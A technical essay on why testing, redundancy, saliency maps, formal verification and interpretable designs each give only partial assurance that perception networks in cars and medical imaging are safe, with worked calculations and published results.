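Well before modern deep networks, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had reached a similar conclusion about software in general, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an engineer should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$, and so treats all rates as equally likely, the chance of another $t$ hours without a failure is

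$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the engineer needs either a billion hours of testing or strong reasons other than testing to trust the program.

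Carmakers usually do have other reasons for confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that these precautions already justify, but also defends the simple calculation as a check on exaggerated claims, because miles that would be too few even if nothing ever changed are certainly too few in practice.

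Opacity affects the statistics through prior confidence. With ordinary software, much of that confidence comes from people reading the design and the code. Nobody can read a network's weights that way, so engineers must get confidence from other sources, such as backup sensors, explanations of the network's outputs, or mathematical proofs about the network.

### What redundancy buys

The National Academies committee suggests adding sensors such as radar and lidar, which can work well when camera-based recognition fails. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera channel or its lidar channel detects a pedestrian, and each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the channels fail independently, the car misses one pedestrian in a million.

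That figure depends heavily on independence. Let $p$ be each channel's failure rate and $\beta$ the share of its failures that have a cause which defeats both channels at once, such as heavy fog. The chance that both fail is then

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this is $0.00005 + 0.0000009$, or about $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The pair misses about one pedestrian in 20,000, which is 20 times fewer than one channel would miss, but 51 times more than we calculated by assuming independence. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

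Channels can also fail together without any shared fault, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 99 pedestrians in 100 are easy and neither channel ever misses them. The hundredth is hard to see, and each channel misses a tenth of such people. Each channel still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. But even if their misses among the hard cases are independent, both miss one in 100 of those people, which is one in 10,000 of all pedestrians. In general, if $\theta$ is the failure rate for a given kind of case, the joint rate is

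$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

so the more the difficulty varies, the less a second channel helps.

Successive images from one camera are an extreme example. If a network missed a pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000, and each miss were independent, its chance of missing that person in 30 consecutive frames would be $10^{-90}$. This figure is far too low, because successive frames look alike and whatever hid the pedestrian in the first probably hides them in the second. Two networks trained on the same labelled images are also likely to share errors. For example, neither will distinguish scooter riders from pedestrians if the labels never did.

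Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers who multiply two small failure rates need evidence that the failures are independent, and that for very low rates, getting this evidence takes about as much testing as measuring the joint rate directly. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one joint miss per million pedestrians requires testing on 3 million pedestrians without a joint miss. Engineers can avoid some of this testing by provoking failures, for instance by driving in fog and checking whether the lidar detects what the camera misses, but this only covers the causes of failure they think of.

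Redundancy can also increase false alarms. If each of two channels raises a false alarm in one case out of 1,000, a car that brakes for either will brake needlessly in nearly two cases out of 1,000, and sudden braking can itself cause crashes.

The committee also suggests that a network could report its own uncertainty, so that the car relies on it only when uncertainty is low. This can work well if the network reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. But showing that its confident answers are wrong less than once in a million again takes 3 million confident answers without an error.

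Redundancy is still a very good way to improve a mediocre error rate, and a 20-fold reduction is well worth the cost of a second sensor. The calculations undermine only the claim that multiplying error rates can show that a system reaches $10^{-9}$.

### What feature attribution can reveal

An explanation could reduce the need for testing if engineers could use it to predict how a network would behave on inputs they hadn't tried. Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the output, often shown as a colour in a saliency map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a family of these methods that includes two of the most widely used, SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

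Methods in this family are *complete* and *linear*. Completeness means that the attributions $\Phi_j$ for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over a baseline $\mu$, which might be the training set or a single black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature. It requires each feature to get the attribution it would have if its function were the entire model.

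Both properties sound reasonable, but an engineer usually wants to know instead whether the output would change if a particular feature changed a little. For the pneumonia classifier, the question is whether the pixels of the metal token affect the diagnosis.

A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is 0.5, the output is 0.7, and the baseline input is 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal $f(0.5) - f(0)$.

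| Network | Output at 0 | Behaviour near 0.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | flat | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | rises steeply | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | flat | 0.5 |

Networks A and B get the same attribution, although a small change in the input changes only B's output. Network C gets a large attribution, although a small change in the input does not change its output. These mismatches occur because the attribution depends on the network's behavior at the baseline, which is far from the input whose surroundings are in question.

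Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output ignores this feature" and "the output depends on it". Sensitivity is the chance that the user detects a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance that the user raises no alarm when there is none. Each is measured on the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its output,

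$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes, first, that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about and, second, that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Attributions work well for linear models because those models don't meet it.

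This result concerns the worst case, so training might still tend to produce networks on which attributions are informative. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. They then changed features directly and compared the effects with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient of the output, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

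The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas a radiologist sees a saliency map as a bright patch over part of a lung. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about maps as doctors use them, though the theorem extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups, which is a reason to prefer methods that score whole regions.

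Other ways of answering the engineer's question remain open. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, the engineer can change the feature many times and watch the output. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the engineer tries $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$, looking for an effect larger than $\epsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

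$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, five tries are enough to find the effect 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 tries are enough to find it over 90% of the time. A computer can easily run that many, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can check a whole image this way.

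The theorem supports Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, at least for this family. It also supports her opponents' view that direct tests can replace explanations, provided someone already suspects the right feature. It does not apply to interpretable models, because a person who can follow the whole computation has more information than an attribution provides.

### Proving that a network obeys a rule

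Formal verification means trying to prove that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in some range. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish it from testing by the guarantee it provides. A successful proof covers infinitely many inputs. If the rule is false, a verification tool can often return a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the rule.

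The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each, where a neuron is one of the weighted sums inside a layer. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores each of five possible instructions. Engineers can write sensible rules for the system, such as one that limits the score for "clear of conflict" whenever an approaching aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own.

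To check a rule, a tool has to handle the network's ReLUs, the steps that set negative sums to zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that without ReLUs, a network is just a set of linear equations, which standard methods handle easily. But each ReLU has two cases, one where the sum is positive and one where it becomes zero, so 300 neurons give $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

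Verification tools avoid most of these combinations by working out the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes $a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The result lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the tool can ignore the case where it is negative. If both ranges were twice as wide, the result would lie between −0.1 and 0.7, and the tool might have to examine both cases. Wider input ranges therefore make a proof much harder.

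Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking rules of this kind for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, since one only has to run the network on it. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is in general as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU can express that condition directly. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

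$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up many such terms, with further neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether its output can reach the number of conditions is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

Some stronger claims about hardness relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Those claims lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The NP-completeness proof still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. No known algorithm is fast on every NP-complete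 problem, and whether one can exist remains open.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, proved that when inputs can be any real number, no algorithm can solve most classification problems exactly, and no algorithm can predict in general when an approximate one will fail. The difficulty arises at the boundaries between classes. A computer that receives a number one digit at a time can never be sure that the number is exactly zero, however many zeros it has read. Boche and colleagues also showed that the problem disappears when inputs come from a fixed set of values, as the pixels of a digital camera do. Their theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a camera network, though the amount of computation required is a real obstacle.

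### How far verification has got

Verification tools have improved quickly despite the problem's worst-case hardness. The 186 checks on ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools in the latest annual competition completed all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

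For image classifiers, the usual rule is local robustness. It requires that the network's answer for one particular image $x$ stay the same when every pixel value changes by no more than $\epsilon$:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') = \arg\max_k f_k(x) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Some checks allow only certain pixels to change, and others describe the change differently. These are the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on several sets of checks in the competition:

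| Task | Weights in the network | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five flight quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Web photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | slight change to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
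| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Tools can now handle some very large networks, such as VGG16 with its 138 million weights, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. On another task, the same tool left 77 of 200 checks undecided, even though the networks had at most 76,000 weights. These networks were built from transformers (the design behind most language models), which contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The tool's developers had also designed the task to leave out cases that were easy to verify. Difficulty depends most on how many neurons might switch between their two cases within the permitted change.

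The permitted changes are also very small compared with those that occur on a road. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for driving. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet no tool proved any case robust, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45. The sample included only three images per network, and the networks were unusual in that their weights take only two values to save computing power. Still, the result shows that a network can be accurate on test images and misclassify images very close to them.

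Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Tan and Le's largest network scored 98.9% on the same set, without any guarantee. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that network is bigger and was first trained on ImageNet, but a carmaker choosing between the two would probably be right to take the more accurate one.

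Verification tools are software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. They also note that many verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so results for cases very close to a boundary can differ in operation.

### Why "this is a pedestrian" resists proof

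A proof of local robustness shows that the network's answer stays the same near one image, not that the answer is right. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a post, a tool can prove that it will keep doing so under every small change in brightness. The proof also doesn't carry over to the next image the camera takes. To estimate how often the network will be robust on new images, an engineer has to sample them, so the rule of three applies again.

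A carmaker wants the network to report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image. To prove that it does, a tool would need a mathematical description of every array of pixels that shows a pedestrian. The equivalent description is easy for ACAS Xu, because "distant" and "slower" are ranges of numbers that the network receives directly. A car's camera delivers about 6.2 million numbers, and no range of any one of them means "pedestrian". The dictionary example in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* illustrated that definitions in words never specify pixels. If someone could write the description in a form that a computer could check, the car could use it in place of the network.

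One way round this is to use a second network to define the images. In one of the competition's tasks, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verification tool treats the generator and the network under test as one large network with five inputs, and tries to prove that the estimated distance is close to the chosen one throughout a small range of inputs. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, eight with a proof and 12 with a counterexample.

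This makes it possible to state a rule about vehicles and distances, which is much closer to what a carmaker needs than a rule about pixels. But the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, which were at most 64 pixels wide. If the generator never produces a vehicle on its side, the proof doesn't cover that case. Somebody still has to establish that the generator's pictures include everything a real camera might record, and the only known way is to compare them with real images.

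## Experiments on whether a network's reasons can be seen

Nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians, so engineers look for other reasons to trust it, such as knowing what its decisions depend on. If a carmaker knew that its network detected people by their outline and not by the pavement beneath them, it could expect the network to work better on unfamiliar streets. Most attempts to find out what a network's decisions depend on begin with a saliency map.

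### How Grad-CAM makes a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used ways to make such a map. The method starts from the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image.

Grad-CAM first works out how much the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, before softmax, would rise if the number in one cell of a grid rose slightly. It averages this over all $Z$ cells, which gives the grid a single weight:

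$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the grids using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one grid responds to leg-like shapes and has a weight of 0.8 for "pedestrian", while another responds to bark and has a weight of −0.5. In a cell at the kerb, the responses are 2 and 1, so the weighted total is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the cell is highlighted. In a cell over a tree, the responses are 0.5 and 2, so the total is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. This is set to zero, and the cell is not highlighted. Software then stretches the grid of totals over the image and colours it.

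The resulting map can mislead in several ways. Stretching the grid, which has only 14 by 14 cells in some common networks, produces a smooth patch that looks more precise than it is. Setting negative totals to zero hides the evidence against a class, though Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted other objects too. A bright patch also doesn't show how the network used that part of the image, as Rudin objected.

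Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which can put the bright patch in the wrong place. For example, a network might have one grid of two cells and a score equal to the left cell's response. The gradients are then 1 and 0, so the weight is their average, 0.5. If the left cell's response is 1 and the right cell's is 4, Grad-CAM gives them values of 0.5 and 2. The right cell is brighter, although it has no effect on the score.

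This particular error can't occur in networks that average each grid over the whole image before computing a score, because every cell then has the same gradient. But those maps have another limitation, which Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) discuss in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Before negative values become zero, the map $M_c$ satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

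where $H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width, $z_c$ is the class score and $b_c$ is a constant. The map is the score itself, spread out over the image. A confident mistake therefore has just as much "evidence" to display as a confident correct answer.

### What happens to the maps when the weights are random

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps. A map that stays the same after this can't help find faults in what the network learned.

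The pictures from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were made random. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same picture of a bird however many layers were random. An edge detector, which involves no training, gave similar pictures. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values within the bird were scrambled, but the bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye would probably have missed the change.

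In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had a sensible basis for its answer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of these results. A handwritten digit sits alone on a blank background, so even an untrained network has nothing else to respond to, and similar maps from trained and untrained networks might both be right. They made images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. On these images, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the checks and highlighted the object that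 determined the label.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps partly with a similarity measure that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different and the method that drew them passes easily. Binder and colleagues also blurred the image regions that each method ranked as important and watched the network's score. By that test Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test.

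They attribute part of the conflict to the lower layers, which keep their trained weights while the upper ones are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, and a good map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. This is a sound reason not to rank methods by the test. It doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps survived the randomisation of every layer, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection might explain it.

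Failing the test is still a warning about a method on a given task, but passing it is weak evidence for the method. The later paper *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified passed, as each was sensitive to randomised weights.

### Whether a map can flag a mistake

To be useful to doctors, a saliency map must not only depend on the network but also show where the disease is. In 2022, Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists who marked the same findings on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven located disease less well than the radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped findings. Harvard Medical School covered the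 study in an article titled *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

Chapagai and colleagues reused that benchmark with newly trained networks. With a convolutional network, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the diseased area for 57.5% of 520 findings. The rate was 38.1% with a transformer and 88.8% for radiologists. When the point falls outside the diseased area, either the map misrepresents the network or the network used something outside that area, and a comparison with radiologists can't show which.

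The main experiment asked whether a map can warn that a particular answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to catch. For each one they computed how concentrated the map was on the chest:

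$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 90% of the map lies inside a chest that fills 60% of the image, $E$ is 1.5. For the convolutional network, $E$ was typically between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. At the NIH, the probability that a correct flag had a higher $E$ than a wrong one was 0.484, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. The corresponding probability for the network's confidence was 0.646.

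In Hanoi, $E$ carried some information about the convolutional network's errors, with a score of 0.618. But a detector tuned at the NIH counted concentrated maps as slight evidence of error, whereas in Hanoi they went with fewer errors, so adding $E$ made the detector worse there. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ cut it only to 50.3%. These Grad-CAM maps had passed Adebayo's randomisation test.

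The study summarised each map in one number and didn't test how radiologists would use the maps, so it doesn't rule out every benefit. But it makes it hard to defend showing a heat map beside a diagnosis as a safeguard for that patient. Testing at the new hospitals also uncovered a problem that no heat map would have shown. With an alarm threshold chosen at the NIH, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still generally gave Stanford patients with the condition higher scores than those without it, so the threshold caused most of the problem, and a hospital can reset the threshold using a sample of its own labelled X-rays.

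### How researchers found the hospital shortcuts

Explanations have a better record at finding faults that recur across thousands of images. The best-known case is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% did.

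The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The combined score was higher than both because many of its comparisons were between a Mount Sinai patient and an NIH patient. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

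Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. When Mount Sinai and the NIH had the same rate of pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were set to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the results are still good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

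The heat maps of the metal token came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, not from their pneumonia network. They show that the token could reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The token wasn't essential for identifying the hospital either, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

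Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. People discovered the reason only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used explanations more directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups had published early in the pandemic. Its positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers and its negative ones from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain.

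Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, along with arrows, image edges and shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generator to turn negative images into positive-looking ones, and it often altered the same markings. They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the detector's output in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

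| Finding | How researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Both detectors did worse elsewhere | Testing at other hospitals |
| The pneumonia network relied on the hospital | Changing the pneumonia rates in the training data |
| A metal token can identify the hospital | Heat maps of a second network |
| Two departments' images differed in format | People looking at the images |
| The COVID-19 detector used side markers | Saliency maps and a generator, then the swap |

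Testing at another hospital measured the drop in performance, and explanations suggested a cause that somebody could confirm and remove. DeGrave and colleagues argue that outside testing alone isn't enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. For example, a network can read a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, and if more men than women have the disease, doing so will raise its score at all of them. They are right, but a saliency map wouldn't help much either, since sex has no single place on an X-ray. Testing the network on men and women separately would be more useful.

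### Looking inside the network

A saliency map concerns one image, whereas feature visualisation is meant to show what one unit of a network responds to in general. The method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures often look like feathers, wheels or eyes.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that someone with access to the network can fake these pictures. They added a small circuit that makes a feather-detecting unit respond to doughnuts instead whenever the input is not a natural photograph. The visualisation then shows a doughnut, though the unit still detects feathers in real photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A manufacturer could therefore choose what the pictures show to a regulator who relies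 on them.

Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that a class's visualisation and real photographs of that class produced in an unaltered network. In most layers, the two were no more alike than the activations for photographs of different classes. The researchers also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its response to a new image than the midpoint between those two responses. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a theory about it.

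Circuit analysis goes further by tracing the weights between units. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced a unit that detects cars back to units that detect windows and wheels. The weights favoured windows in the upper part of the pattern and wheels in the lower part, which is a sensible basis for detecting a car. In the next layer, however, the network spread the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. An engineer may therefore not find a single unit that detects pedestrians.

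Sparse autoencoders are the main response to this mixing. They rewrite a layer's activity $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, chosen so that only a few of the amounts $a_i$ are above zero for any one image:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activity, $b$ is a fixed offset and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours small amounts. A researcher can name a direction from the images in which its amount is largest, then remove that direction from the activity and see whether the output changes, a test that feature visualisation lacks.

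In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Only 10% to 15% of the directions the autoencoders found gave reliable control over CLIP's output. Suppressing selected directions made CLIP less easily fooled by misleading words written on objects. But in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that training the same kind of autoencoder on slightly different data can produce very different directions. An engineer can therefore use the method to find and test a suspicious feature, but not to conclude that a network has no others.

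### Networks built around prototypes

The interpretable image classifier that Rudin described is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Ordinary convolutional layers turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The network compares these with stored prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a real training image. If $d$ is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

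$$s = \ln\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. A close match with $d^2 = 0.25$ scores about 1.6, and a poor one with $d^2 = 4$ scores about 0.2. For each prototype the network keeps the best match anywhere in the image, and the class score is a weighted sum of those matches. A user can look at each pair of patches and see how many points it added.

On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy compared with an ordinary network depended on which network it was built on. With VGG-16 it reached 76.1%, against 74.6% for the ordinary version. With ResNet-34 it reached 79.2%, against 82.3%, and the largest loss with any network was 3.5 percentage points. These results support Rudin's claim that such models come close to opaque ones in accuracy, though a carmaker might not accept three more errors in every hundred images.

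The harder objection is that the network's measure of similarity may not match a person's. A prototype network's final sum is easy to follow, but opaque deep layers compute the similarity scores that go into it. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding noise too faint for people to notice can change which patches match a prototype. It also shows that image compression could affect the scores, which a user comparing two pictures of a bird's wing could not tell from the pictures.

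Newer designs involve similar compromises. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes HiT, a transformer that computes its answer as a sum of contributions from separate patches. Its maps of these contributions changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. But the maps show only where the evidence is, and people still have to guess what the network saw there.

### Concepts that a doctor can correct

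Concept bottleneck models express the evidence for an answer as named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict human concepts from an image and then the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer was the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4.

Suppose such a model grades each concept from 0 to 3 and computes

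$$\text{severity} = 0.4 + 0.5 \times \text{spurs} + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.3 \times \text{hardened bone}$$

For one patient, the network predicts 2 for spurs, 2 for narrowing and 1 for hardened bone. The severity is 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.9, which rounds to grade 3. The doctor notices that the patient bent the knee during the scan, which made the joint look narrower than it is. The doctor changes the narrowing to 0, and the severity drops to 1.7, which rounds to grade 2. With an opaque network, the doctor could only accept or reject a grade of 3.

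In the experiments, supplying the correct values for just two concepts reduced the typical error on knees from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the concept models did as well as an opaque one on knees, with errors of about 0.42 to 0.44. On birds, the opaque network was right 82.5% of the time. A concept model reached 80.1% when its two stages were trained together and 76.0% when they were trained separately. The 112 bird concepts, such as wing colour, evidently left out something that the opaque network used.

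Training the stages together can let information unrelated to a concept pass through the bottleneck. The first stage passes on a score such as 0.83 rather than a yes or no, and the extra digits can carry that information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but used images of other digits. Both concepts were false for every image, so a bottleneck that passed on only the concepts would have done no better than guessing. The model did clearly better because its scores for "4" and "5" varied with the shape of the digit.

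This leakage matters most when a doctor corrects a score. If the score for narrowing also contains some information about the patient's age or the type of scanner, replacing it with the doctor's value removes that information too, and the grade may change for reasons that neither the doctor nor the engineer intended. Passing on only a yes or no instead of the score prevents most of the leakage but usually lowers accuracy.

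Concept models also used to need people to label every concept. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) avoided this by using a language model to list the concepts and CLIP to score them. Their model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the opaque network it was built on. But Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) showed in *VLG-CBM* that a model with enough concepts can be accurate even when the concepts are random. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts as labelled. A more convincing test is to limit how many concepts each decision can use, then correct them one at a time and check that the answer changes as an expert would expect.

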